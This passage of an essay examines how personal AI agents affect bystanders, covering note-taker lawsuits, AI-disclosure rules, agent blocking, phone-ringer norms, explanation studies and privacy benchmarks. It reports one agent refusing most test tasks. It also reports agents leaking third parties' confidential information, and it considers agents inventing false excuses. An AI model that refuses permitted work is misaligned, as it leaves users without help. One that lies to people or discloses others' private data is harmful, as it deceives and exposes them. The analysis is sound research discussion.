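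Otter argued that its note-taker was an invited participant and the host's own recording tool. On 13 August 2026, a federal court in California rejected this defense at an early stage. An earlier decision had treated a software provider as an extension of its customer, but the court distinguished Otter because it allegedly kept the recordings and used them for its own commercial purposes. The court allowed claims under federal and California wiretap law and Illinois's biometric privacy law to proceed, and dismissed several others, including those based on computer-access laws. National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* points out that the ruling does not establish that Otter broke any law.

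Under this reasoning, Charlie has more protection from Otter than from Alice. A note-taker that gave Alice the transcript and used nothing for itself might count as her tool under the rule against outside eavesdroppers. Charlie could still rely on California's separate rule on recording confidential conversations, but he would have to show that this one was confidential. The court found that it was not enough for two plaintiffs to call their conversations "private" or "sensitive" without describing them, whereas a third had described a call with a medical professional.

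Illinois law also requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting voiceprints, which a program can use to recognize speakers. Braswell (2026), in *AI-Powered Call Transcription Tools Present Class Action BIPA Risk*, puts the damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, unless the actual damages are higher. He warns that businesses that use note-takers may be liable, as well as those that make them.

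Otter's privacy policy left customers to get consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties," according to Mondaq's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*. Alice would therefore have to ask Charlie and Dave to agree to uses of their voices that she does not control or fully understand. The plaintiffs argue that few participants see this policy.

Other companies face similar claims. *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* (Ruehr) mentions a complaint that Granola's note-taker joined video calls without participants' knowledge. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that by October 2026, plaintiffs were also suing over voice agents and built-in assistants. Consent to recording may therefore matter whenever a personal agent makes a phone call and keeps a transcript.

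### Telling people that the caller is an AI

People can refuse to deal with an agent only if they know it is one. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. They must be told clearly, and no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to certain systems used in law enforcement.

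If Alice's agent phones a restaurant in Lyon, the person who answers should therefore learn at once that the caller is software, and can hang up. The duty to disclose this falls on the company that provides the agent, so Alice cannot waive it to make her agent more persuasive. But Article 50 does not give the restaurant a right to speak to a human, and it does not protect Charlie when he overhears Alice's phone, because he is not interacting with the agent.

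Muse calls businesses in the United States, which has no equally general federal rule. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. That law requires prior consent for many calls to homes and mobile phones but offers less protection to a shop that answers a landline.

Disclosure rules that cover only AI callers would not require a company to tell businesses when a human caller is working for an agent, or to tell users when a stranger is handling their request. After businesses hung up on Muse, Meta tested a "human concierge," in which contractors quietly placed some of the calls. It enabled the test for half its employees, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Employees worried that sensitive information could leak to the contractors. A Meta vice president acknowledged that starting without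 proper disclosures "was a miss," and the company withdrew the feature for the time being.

### Services that shut agents out

Some companies refuse agents altogether. On 20 September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site, after asking Meta to remove the site from Muse (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that users who tried to shop there through Muse saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had accepted.

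Amazon objected that Meta's Muse agent did not identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests to the site, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon was also concerned that Muse could see customers' account pages and purchase history. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them, but that does not address this concern.

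Resy does not allow unapproved agents either, and has locked out users whose agents kept checking for tables. This may help other diners, who could otherwise lose tables to people whose agents check most often. But Resy decided this for them, just as Amazon decided for the sellers on its site, some of whom might have welcomed Muse's customers.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse. It has its own shopping agent, and its advertising business brings in more than $68 billion, but personalized ads cannot sway an agent the way they sway a person. By late November, Amazon and Meta were discussing a deal to let Muse in, according to a Fortune report summarized in AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency*. The talks reportedly center on search results and ads.

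Amazon can bargain because it controls access to something Muse's users want. A small restaurant can at least hang up on an agent that calls. Charlie controls nothing that Alice's agent needs, so he has a say only if the developer designs the agent to give him one.

### When asking is itself an interruption

A vibrating finger ring disturbs people too. Suppose each alert disturbs a person by *a*, a ringtone disturbs them by *d*, and a share *v* of calls ends in a veto. Polling disturbs each person by *a* on every call and spares them *d* only when someone vetoes, so it reduces disturbance only if *v* is greater than *a*/*d*. During the pauses in the card game, at most one call in five ended in a veto, so for polling to reduce disturbance, an alert would have had to be less than a fifth as disturbing as a ringtone. This calculation leaves out any harm a veto does to the caller.

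An agent can reduce this burden by asking only when the answer could change its decision. For example, it does not need to ask people in a library whether a loud ringtone would bother them. Charlie could also state a lasting preference, such as accepting vibration but not ringing, so Alice's agent would not have to ask him each time.

The agent could also ask the caller, who is already on the phone and knows why he is calling. *Knock, knock! Who's there?* describes two field studies of Telling Calls, an application that let callers describe their circumstances and what a call was about. Bob could report his accident without disturbing anyone in the meeting, but he could also pretend that a chat was urgent.

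### When people abuse a veto

One participant in the card game worried that strangers on a bus could disable his or her phone. Marti and Schmandt replied that the sensors would let only people in the same conversation veto a call. But a sensor excludes people when they talk over its wearer, so it is unclear how it would exclude a silent passenger nearby. If the sensors did reliably exclude strangers, the people near Alice in the theater would have no veto either, despite their strong claim to quiet.

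Marti proposed a separate device, called Room Memory, for such places. It would record how people in a room usually handle calls and send a summary to any phone on request. The owner could also set a default, such as banning calls in one section of a restaurant. A theater manager could use it to protect the audience without giving every stranger control over Alice's phone.

Anonymity makes abuse harder to punish, but it also lets Dave veto his manager's call without fear. Anonymity works poorly in small groups. If Alice and Dave are the only people in the conversation and Alice did not veto the call, she knows Dave did. Marti also considered giving people's vetoes different weights, perhaps according to their rank in a company. That would require the system to identify them, and would give Dave less say than his manager in the cases where he most needs protection. Limiting how many vetoes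 each person can cast in a week would discourage careless use without favoring managers.

### When people do not answer

Marti and Schmandt's phone treats 10 seconds without a veto as permission to ring. But Dave may not have felt the vibration, or may still be deciding. Similarly, when a video call displays a notice that an AI is recording, Dave may stay because he agrees to be recorded or because he does not dare walk out of his manager's meeting.

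A developer can choose the agent's default based on how much harm misreading someone's silence would do. A ringtone lasts a few seconds, and not ringing could leave Bob without help, so ringing may be a reasonable default for a call that could be urgent. But Dave cannot easily take back his voice once a company has trained a model on it, so the agent should wait for a clear yes before recording him.

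An agent can't always ask the people affected. Before telling Bob that Alice is in a meeting with Charlie, Alice's agent can ask Charlie, but it may be unable to reach someone mentioned in an old email. In that case, it can postpone a message that isn't urgent, follow any preference the person has already stated, or fall back on the norms of the setting. Asking can also reveal information, since Charlie would learn from the question that Bob had called. Here the agent can avoid the problem by leaving Charlie's name out of the message.

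## Whether an explanation excuses the intrusion

An agent that cannot ask Charlie before the phone rings can still tell him afterward why it rang, as people do. Ajmeri and colleagues suppose that if Alice takes a call in a meeting and then tells the others it was from her sick father, they may excuse her.

How much an explanation helps depends on what bothered Charlie. If he thought Alice was treating the meeting as less important than a chat, a good reason removes his complaint. Alice's wish to be reachable in emergencies then hardly conflicts with Charlie's wish for consideration. But if he minded losing track of the discussion, the reason doesn't undo that. He may stop scowling only because it would look heartless to complain when someone has just crashed his car. The conflict is then as large as before, but Alice's agent no longer has any sign of it.

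Poros avoided this question by assuming that once an explanation is accepted, a ringing phone is as welcome as a silent one. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh's 2022 study makes the same assumption, but the consequences are easier to see there because the agents learn explicit rules that anyone can read.

### Agents that cite their rules

Each of Agrawal and colleagues' agents keeps up to 30 rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring." It starts with none and learns as follows:

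1. When a call comes in, the agent finds the rules whose conditions fit the place, the caller's relationship to the phone's owner and the urgency. If these rules suggest too few actions, it makes up new rules at random.
2. It compares the rewards that the rules predict for ringing and for silence, giving more weight to rules that have predicted accurately. It usually takes the better action but sometimes picks one at random.
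3. It combines the resulting payoffs and sanctions into one reward. Each rule that supported the action then moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward that reward, so a rule that predicted 1 and earned 2 now predicts 1.1.
4. If a general rule predicts more accurately than a narrower one, it can replace it.
5. From time to time, the agent combines the conditions of two successful rules and randomly adds or removes some. When its list is full, it deletes rules that have done badly.

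Some of the agents also explain their choices by citing the rules behind them. Suppose Alice's agent lets the phone ring for a call about Bob's accident and cites two rules, "ring for urgent calls" and "ring for friends." Charlie's agent follows only the first, so it weighs that rule against "stay silent in meetings," the rule that Alice's agent broke. As in Poros, Charlie's agent accepts the explanation if it would have let the phone ring too.

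The researchers compared these agents with learning agents that gave no explanations and with fixed agents, which followed the same starting norms as in Poros. They ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps. Selfish agents counted only their user's payoff, and considerate agents counted only other people's. In the mixed society, half the agents weighted both payoffs equally, a quarter were selfish and a quarter considerate. Each table cell gives social experience first, then cohesion.

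| Society | Fixed | Learning, no explanations | Learning, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.68; 27.06% | 1.21; 55.65% | 1.94; 88.81% |
| Selfish | 0.68; 27.09% | 1.10; 49.20% | 1.55; 68.46% |
| Considerate | 0.69; 27.11% | 0.97; 69.72% | 1.93; 77.48% |
| Mixed | 0.67; 26.99% | 1.12; 57.55% | 1.76; 77.69% |

Explaining agents did best in every society. The selfish society shows the effect of explanations most clearly, because its agents arrived at the same two norms with or without them, ringing for urgent calls and ignoring casual calls from strangers. Explanations still raised experience by 0.45 and cohesion by 19 percentage points. Most of that gain probably came from neighbors who heard much the same ringing and accepted it. Agrawal and colleagues also attribute the improvement to acceptance.

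### Why the agents learned to ring for every call

In the equal-weight society, the explaining agents developed only one general norm, to ring for every call, and 91.2% of agents adopted it. Agents that did not explain themselves were more cautious and learned to ring for urgent calls, for calls from family, friends and colleagues, and at home or in an emergency room.

Considerate agents with explanations learned to ring for every call, urgent or casual. The mixed society rang only for urgent calls and for people the phone's owner knew, because its selfish members preferred to ignore casual calls from strangers.

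The society that adopted the general norm had the highest experience and cohesion in the study. Yet under that norm, Alice's phone would ring aloud in her important meeting because Bob wanted to talk, which most people would call a failure.

The reason is in the payoff tables. When Bob calls to chat and only Charlie is in the room, silence has a total payoff of 0.5 and an unexplained ring has a total of 0, as before. If Charlie's agent accepts an explanation, Charlie's payoff for the ring rises from −1 to +1, which raises the total for ringing to 2.

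Charlie's agent accepts an explanation whenever it too would have let the phone ring, whether or not the reason is good. An agent that rings for every call therefore accepts "I ring for every call" as an explanation. Answering usually benefits both the caller and the phone's owner, so agents have a reason to ring more often. As they do, they accept more of one another's rings, which further increases the benefit of ringing.

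The tables also give silence a negative score once ringing has become normal. A neighbor who expects a phone to ring in a meeting gets −1 if it stays silent, so the tables count an undisturbed meeting as a harm to Charlie. Keeping the phone silent for Bob's chat would therefore score 0 − 0.5 − 1 = −1.5.

Agrawal and colleagues did not test a weaker effect of explanations, but under their payoffs, the choice between ringing and silence depends on how strong that effect is. If acceptance removed only half of Charlie's annoyance, he would get −0.5 for the ring. Ringing for the chat would then score 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as silence.

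The next table, also calculated from their payoffs, shows what happens when Dave is in the room too. It counts the two coworkers separately and assumes that both accept the explanation but would still enjoy quiet.

| Effect of the explanation | Each coworker's payoff for a ring | Accident: ring vs. silence | Chat: ring vs. silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 vs. 0.5 | −1 vs. 1.5 |
| Removes half the annoyance | −0.5 | 1 vs. 0.5 | 0 vs. 1.5 |
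| Removes all the annoyance | 0 | 2 vs. 0.5 | 1 vs. 1.5 |
| Makes the ring as good as quiet | 1 | 4 vs. 0.5 | 3 vs. 1.5 |

If explanations remove half or even all of the annoyance, the phone rings for the accident and stays silent for the chat, as most people would want. It rings for the accident once explanations remove slightly more than a quarter of the annoyance, but it rings for the chat only if Charlie and Dave enjoy hearing it. Explanations can therefore justify an exception for emergencies even if they work only moderately well, and the study's strange norm comes from assuming that they work far better.

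### Scowls, warnings and punishments

A bystander can also respond with something milder than a penalty. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) compared three responses in a simulated pandemic, where healthy agents wanted infected ones to stay out of public places. A sanction forced an infected agent into quarantine. A "tell" was an explicit warning that this could happen, and a "hint" was a sign of disapproval, such as coldness, from which the agent had to infer the warning.

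The researchers simulated 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They kept the total amount of communication the same in every society where agents communicated.

| How agents responded to violations | Infected agents who stayed home | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 61% | 0.19 |
| Sanctions only | 96% | 0.26 |
| Sanctions and tells | 95% | 0.26 |
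| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 95% | 0.23 |
| Sanctions and hints | 99% | 0.31 |

Hints worked best, partly because they were designed to make the receiver feel bad immediately as well as warn of punishment, while a tell only warned. When agents expressed emotions that carried no warning, goal satisfaction was slightly lower than with sanctions alone. Vaccination also reached about 94% with hints but no more than 37% in the other societies with sanctions, so the agents' higher satisfaction may not come from better communication about staying home.

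In the ringer example, the result suggests that an agent may learn as much from a scowl as from a formal complaint. If so, an explanation that only embarrasses Charlie into hiding his scowl would remove useful evidence. Tzeng and colleagues also assume that agents interpret one another's signals correctly, but in one of their examples a woman may wrongly think a man's coldness is meant for her. Alice's agent could make the same mistake if Charlie frowns at a spreadsheet just as the phone rings.

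### How people respond to excuses

Psychologists distinguish three ways of accounting for bad behavior. In an apology, people accept responsibility and express regret. In an excuse, they blame something outside their control, as Patron X could blame an alarm he did not know about. In a justification, they accept responsibility but argue that what they did was right. If Alice says her phone rang because Bob had been in an accident, she is justifying the ring, since her agent let it ring on purpose.

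Explanations in general reduce hostility. *To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people considered a decision or event and how they responded, for example by cooperating or retaliating. Excuses tended to work better than justifications, but an agent that rings deliberately has to justify its decision.

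The experiments closest to Alice's case are about people who arrive late to meetings. In two studies, Mroz and Allen (2019), *To Excuse or Not to Excuse*, found that giving an excuse made a better impression than giving no explanation, while the benefit of an apology was less clear. They suggest that someone who says nothing breaks two norms, by being late and by not acknowledging it. According to the theory they use, mitigating facts help most if people hear them before deciding who is responsible. Alice's agent should therefore give its reason as the phone rings, not after the meeting.

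In *Explanations*, a study of customers whom a business had let down, apologies and excuses satisfied the customers more than justifications did, but only when they thought the explanation was good.

Schuster, Lindermayer and colleagues (2023), in *Does It All Harm the Same?*, studied "phubbing," or paying attention to a phone instead of the person one is with. They showed 324 people a video filmed from the viewpoint of someone having lunch with a colleague who keeps using a phone. In one version, the colleague explains that their mother is being discharged from the hospital. In others, the colleague wants the score of a handball match, asks permission to check it, keeps up eye contact or offers no explanation.

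The news about the mother reduced the harm that phone use did to viewers' opinion of the colleague and the relationship, apparently by making viewers feel less excluded. Nobody in the meeting is ignoring Charlie in particular, so an explanation may have less harm to undo in his case.

All these results concern what people think of the person who misbehaved or how fairly they feel treated. They support the view that reasons reduce disapproval, but they are much weaker evidence about whether reasons reduce the disturbance itself. The students who heard a phone ring during a video missed information that no explanation could have supplied. Reasons may still affect more than disapproval. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by McDaniel and Wesselmann in which people felt less distracted, as well as less excluded, when the reason for the phone use was important rather than trivial.

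People can also accept a reason and still object to the act. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on robots that break one norm to uphold another. Telling people which norms and values the robot had upheld reduced their disapproval more than explaining why it acted. It also restored trust, even among people who disagreed with the robot's choice. They still blamed the robot for the particular act while trusting its general competence.

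Charlie might respond to Alice's agent in the same way. He could think it sensible to let emergency calls through and still wish this one had not come during his presentation. A payoff table with one number for Charlie cannot represent both reactions. If his acceptance raises that number to +1, the agent treats him as having enjoyed the noise when he only trusted its judgment.

In the simulations, Charlie's agent receives the explanation and decides whether to accept it, but Charlie hears an unexplained ring unless the agent passes the reason on. Every human experiment described here depends on the person knowing the reason. However, if Charlie's own phone buzzes to tell him, it interrupts him a second time.

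### What explaining gives away

The reasons people find most persuasive are often private. Alice's coworkers may forgive her for taking a call once they learn it was from her sick father, but then they also know that he is sick. She may not want them to know, and Bob may feel the same about news of his accident.

An agent that cites rules discloses a little less than Poros, which reveals everything. Agrawal and colleagues' explaining agents still revealed about 80% of the context on average. When several rules supported a decision, the agent cited them all, so an explanation could include facts that its audience did not need.

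*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* describes agents that are more selective about the reasons they give. In its main example, Bella doesn't wear a mask at the office because the risk of infection is low and because masks give her eczema. A colleague who cares about health needs to hear only about the low risk, so Bella leaves out her skin condition. The agents similarly withhold a private fact if it is relevant to neither side's values.

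In a simulation with 200 agents, those that gave selective explanations preserved 25% of private information, while those that shared all their information or all their rules preserved almost none. Observers accepted 60% of the selective explanations and 58% of the fuller ones. Selective explanations also scored higher on social experience (0.70, compared with 0.62 for sharing all rules and 0.59 for sharing all information). More detail brought no benefit, at least in a simulation where agents knew what their observers valued.

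Alice's agent could similarly tell Charlie and Dave that the call was urgent without mentioning Bob or the accident. It is unclear whether this would satisfy them. The colleague in the lunch video gave a specific reason, and someone with a poor reason might also say "it's urgent".

### White lies and false urgency

An agent can avoid disclosing a private reason by inventing another. It could tell Charlie that Bob's chat was urgent, or that the phone rang by mistake. An agent that learns from people's reactions might be especially likely to tell the second lie, because excuses tend to work better than justifications. An agent could also tell Bob that Alice is in a meeting when she doesn't feel like talking, a white lie many people tell to spare a friend's feelings.

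The simulations offer no guidance on false explanations because Tzeng and colleagues assume that all communication is honest, though they acknowledge that real people may deceive or withhold information. OpenAI's rule against inventing a bereavement to get a refund would presumably also forbid inventing an emergency. A practical reason for such a rule is that Charlie can often tell when an emergency is invented. If he hears Alice laughing a few seconds into an "urgent" call, he will have less reason to believe her agent next time, when the emergency may be real.

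Callers have an even clearer incentive to lie. In the payoff tables, Bob gains a full point if a false claim of urgency gets his casual call through, and the tables include no penalty for lying.

By the earlier calculation from the Poros payoffs, when Charlie is alone in the room, the phone should ring if the chance of an emergency is above one in four. Suppose that 5 of every 100 calls are urgent and that all 5 callers say so. If 16 of the other 95 callers also claim urgency, only 5 of the 21 claims are true. That is less than one in four, so the phone should ignore them all, and Bob would get no help after his accident because other callers had lied.

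A developer who considers a missed emergency a hundred times as bad as a disturbance would let the phone ring even if all 95 casual callers lied. The lies would then harm Charlie and Dave, who would hear every call. Instructing the agent to distrust all claims of urgency, as one of the loyalty tests does, would protect them but fail Bob.

Checking claims afterward may work better. Alice knows by the end of a call whether it was urgent, so her agent could ask her and give less weight to future claims from callers who exaggerated. This would discourage exaggeration by friends and colleagues, who call repeatedly, but it would not help with a first-time caller, who could be a salesperson or could be Bob using a passerby's phone because his own broke in the crash.

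### An experiment with real bystanders

To find out whether explaining a phone call does more than make the interruption seem polite, researchers would need to study people who actually hear the phone. They could randomly assign real work meetings to four conditions: no ring, an unexplained ring, a ring with a trivial reason, or a ring with a serious one. Every ring would have the same sound and length.

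The researchers would record open reactions, such as scowls and remarks, and ask each person privately how annoyed they were. They would also test what people remembered of the discussion during the ring. *A third-person perspective on phubbing* also measured onlookers' feelings, by showing 160 people photos of others being snubbed for a phone, but the photos didn't interrupt the participants as a ring would.

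If people accept a serious reason for the interruption, they should both show and report less annoyance than those who heard an unexplained ring. If the reason only keeps them from complaining, they will scowl less but report just as much annoyance. The payoff tables imply a stronger prediction, that people who accept the reason will be as content as those whose meeting was never interrupted. The memory test would show whether the people who accepted the reason had still missed part of the discussion.

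The phone should belong to a manager in some meetings and to a junior employee in others, because Dave has more reason to hide his annoyance from his boss. Repeating the experiment over several weeks would show whether people become less willing to accept an excuse. At the end, the researchers could ask each person to choose privately whether phones should ring for such calls at the next meeting, since someone who forgives Alice once may still prefer that phones stay silent.

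## Whether an assistant can tell what others expect

Before Alice's agent can follow a norm, weigh Charlie's annoyance or explain why the phone rang, it has to understand the situation. It must detect that Alice is in a meeting and know that the others there expect phones to stay quiet except in emergencies. It must then set the ringer and write to Bob accordingly. Every service needs this understanding except one that refuses all agents.

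The agent can fail to sense the setting, know its norms or act on them. If it got each of these right 90% of the time and the mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only 73% of the time. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately, so a high score on one test is weak evidence that an agent would treat Charlie well.

### Sensing the setting

In an early sensing experiment, reported in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2003), Scott Hudson, James Fogarty and colleagues recorded four office workers and asked them at random moments how interruptible they were. Coders noted details that a simple sensor could have detected, such as whether anyone was talking. Statistical models based on these details identified the moments when the workers least wanted an interruption with about 78% accuracy. In related work that Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues published in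 2005, people who watched the recordings were right about 77% of the time.

A few crude signals therefore worked about as well as a human observer. But the models predicted the state of the office's occupant, who corresponds to Alice. If Alice is only half listening while Charlie presents his budget, such a model might correctly classify her as interruptible and let her phone ring. To protect Charlie from the interruption, its developers would have needed his answers too.

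More recent systems often have the same focus. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe earlier assistants that use cameras, microphones and other sensors to choose a good moment to approach their user, such as a break between tasks. They also cite research in which users expected an agent to recognize who else was present before deciding whether to speak. In their own study, 26 AI practitioners designed assistants that could infer what people were thinking. Based on these designs, they recommend that such assistants consider the social setting, changes from moment to moment and differences between individuals. The study was a design exercise and did not measure how accurately any assistant could make these inferences.

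### Knowing the norms

An agent may see a scene clearly and still misjudge what to do. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from a participant's point of view. The model has to choose both the best action and the best reason for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The norm of helping conflicts with the norm of staying safe, and the best answer is to move to dry ground first.

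The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Giving the same answer to every question would have scored about 25%. The researchers examined mistakes on 100 of the tasks and attributed more than 70% of the mistakes to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception.

The human score should be read with caution. Two people checked each question, and the researchers settled their disagreements, so the test favors situations with a defensible best answer. People might agree much less on whether Alice should take Bob's call if he has locked himself out of his apartment. *EGONORMIA* also tested models from 2025 and earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to the newest models' abilities.

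Simpler tests give much higher scores. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 98.75% accurate on written descriptions and 92.5% on images. That test covered only five norms, and the models did worse on metanorms, which concern how people should respond when someone breaks a norm. An agent could therefore recognize that a loud ring breaks a norm but not whether Charlie would be right to complain.

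Multiple-choice questions may also reveal too little about how a model reasons. *NoRA* (2026) criticizes *EGONORMIA* for this and instead examines how models connect what they see to reasons and possible actions. Alice's agent has to come up with possible actions itself, without a list of five that includes the right one.

Some norms are local, so a model cannot have learned them from its training data. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and other public places with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as avoiding one exit or queuing in a zigzag. Any agent that broke the norm was marked with a red X that everyone could see. The model, as a newcomer, had 200 steps to work out the norm, and then had to complete new tasks without breaking it.

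The best model succeeded in 55.3% of the new tasks. Models sometimes changed their behavior after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from seeing others comply or receive sanctions, and additional training barely helped with this. Alice can learn to silence her phone by seeing Charlie scowl when Dave's rings. An agent with the models' weakness would first have to let her phone ring and receive a scowl itself. Learning would also be more difficult in a real meeting, because a scowl is harder to notice than a red X and may have nothing to do with the phone.

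### Acting on what the agent knows

Tests based on contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow as its setting's norms allow, have also found that a model may correctly answer that a fact is private and then disclose it while carrying out a task. PrivacyLens, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, was designed to reveal this gap. It started from 493 short specifications of sensitive information flows, each stating who would tell whom what about which person. It expanded these into stories and then into records of an agent at work, to compare a model's answers about privacy with the messages it wrote for its user.

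*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that PrivacyLens found that models' answers about whether to share information did not reliably predict what they did, and that leading models leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions. A developer who only asked Alice's agent whether it should tell Bob about Charlie's complaint would learn little about what the agent would write to Bob.

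Newer tests give agents more information that they could reveal. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on everyday requests in a simulated workspace with messages, a calendar, a to-do list and other applications. Each of the 117 scenarios specified what the agent had to share and what it had to leave out. The table shows four of the agents.

| Agent | Shared everything required | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it did not refuse |
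|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Twelve of the 15 agents leaked information in more than half the scenarios. GPT-5.4 rarely did, partly because it refused so often, a pattern that also appeared in the loyalty tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always completed the task, but it also disclosed something it should not have in nearly every scenario.

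The researchers searched for scenarios that made other models leak and kept the most effective ones, so these figures do not show how often agents leak in ordinary use. They are better for comparing agents, and the differences between agents are large.

In a separate part of the study, the agents had to operate the applications themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output. In one, to give Nora a status update, the user told the agent to check the to-do list and send her what remained. The agent sent all 12 items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner. Some users might say the agent did what they asked. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that judgments about what is appropriate vary across cultures, organizations and individuals.

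When simple instructions had an agent name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, average leakage across three models fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the runs they did not refuse. The share of scenarios in which the models included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The instructions contained no answers to particular scenarios, so the models seem to have had much of the relevant knowledge already and failed to apply it.

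The trade-off between sharing what a task requires and preventing leaks does not seem inevitable. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it is a structural feature of current systems. The study had pairs of agents talk to each other, for example as a patient's assistant and a psychiatrist, and models that shared more of what the task required also leaked more. But it tested only seven open-weight models, mostly small ones. Claude Opus 4.7 combined a high completion rate with little leakage, and the instructions above improved both at once.

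They also found that leakage rose by up to three times when a conversation lasted six turns instead of one, which may matter more for personal agents. If Bob's agent asks Alice's agent why she is busy, how long the meeting will last and who else is there, each answer may seem harmless, but together they could identify the meeting and its purpose.

A message can also reveal something without stating it. *InferPriv* (2026) counts a reply as a leak if an honest recipient could use general knowledge to infer a sensitive fact from it. By this standard, leaving Charlie's name out of the message to Bob may not be enough. If the agent writes that Alice is helping a colleague with a complaint against his manager, and Bob knows that Alice works closely with only one man, he can guess that the colleague is Charlie.

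Group conversations make choosing words even harder, because each message reaches several people. *MuPPET* (2026) tests an assistant that speaks for one employee in a discussion among coworkers and has access to memories of that employee's private conversations. A fact that an employee would happily share with a coworker might be unsuitable if their manager is reading too.

### When the information is about someone else

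Most of these tests check whether an agent protects the user's own information, so an agent could pass them and still reveal someone else's. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three of its user's direct reports into an update for a colleague. This harmed people who had no control over the agent and might never learn of the disclosure.

Hussain and colleagues asked eight open models questions about 97 short stories in which the same data, such as group photos, contact lists or meeting notes, concerned several people. Six models recognized more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to more than one person. But seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people involved, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing would be appropriate.

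The high scores for recognizing shared ownership are weak evidence because the correct answer was always "yes." Sharing was also always inappropriate, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly on that question. The questions about who was involved are more informative because a model could not answer them with a fixed response. An agent that does not realize a calendar entry is also about Charlie has no reason to consider what he expects.

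The models in this test only answered questions. A test closer to Alice's case would have agents send messages, and would count leaks about her separately from leaks about Charlie and Dave. It would also include cases where sharing someone else's information is right, such as telling a doctor about Bob's injuries after the accident.

### What people themselves expect

An agent can meet people's expectations only if those people have some. For *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home*, Luria, Zheng and colleagues (2020) discussed cartoon stories about future home assistants with 54 people from 18 families in the Pittsburgh area. The researchers call this method speed dating because participants consider many possible futures for a few minutes each. The situations the researchers had in mind included a mother-in-law asking the assistant where her daughter-in-law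 was and a teenager asking it to lie about homework.

The families broadly agreed that parents should have more access than children, although older teenagers were more likely to want equal access. They also agreed that people who live in the home should have more access than visitors. Several participants thought the assistant should not look through a guest's data unless the guest asked it to, which would protect a bystander from the household's own agent.

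Almost everyone wanted the assistant to alert parents in an emergency, but they disagreed about what counted as one. One parent wanted to hear only about threats to life, while another wanted to know about "even an orange flag." Similarly, Alice's coworkers could all accept that phones may ring in emergencies but disagree about whether Bob's locked door is an emergency.

They also disagreed about whom the assistant should serve in a conflict. One child thought a personal agent should be loyal to its owner but did not know what a family's shared agent should do. People were reacting to hypothetical stories in front of their relatives, so teenagers in particular may not have been fully frank.

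In a larger study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States whether an assistant could share particular data to complete a task. On average, participants chose "always share" 55.6% of the time for entertainment but 22.2% for finance. Choices also varied within each domain, so even a rule for a single domain, such as "travel data may be shared", would often be wrong.

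The researchers' system nevertheless predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly by combining a person's earlier choices with those of similar people. Without any earlier choices from the person, it was right 66.9% of the time. Alice's agent would usually have no earlier choices from a stranger, and often none from Dave.

But most of the questions concerned participants' own data. One exception was a child's name, which participants withheld 65.1% of the time. Permission also doesn't always reflect what people would want if they understood the situation. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they allowed the assistant to share it 78.2% of the time. Charlie might agree to let Alice's agent record a meeting because he wrongly assumes it cannot take notes any other way.

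*Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes how an agent could turn such predictions into norms. Each preference is a number from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). To compare two people, the agent adds up the differences between their known preferences. It then estimates a person's unknown preference by averaging the preferences of the most similar people on the same question.

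Suppose Alice's agent wants to know whether it may mention Charlie to callers, and has the following information about three other colleagues:

| Person | Loud ring in a meeting | AI recording of a meeting | Being named to callers | Difference from Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | −1 | −0.5 | Unknown | |
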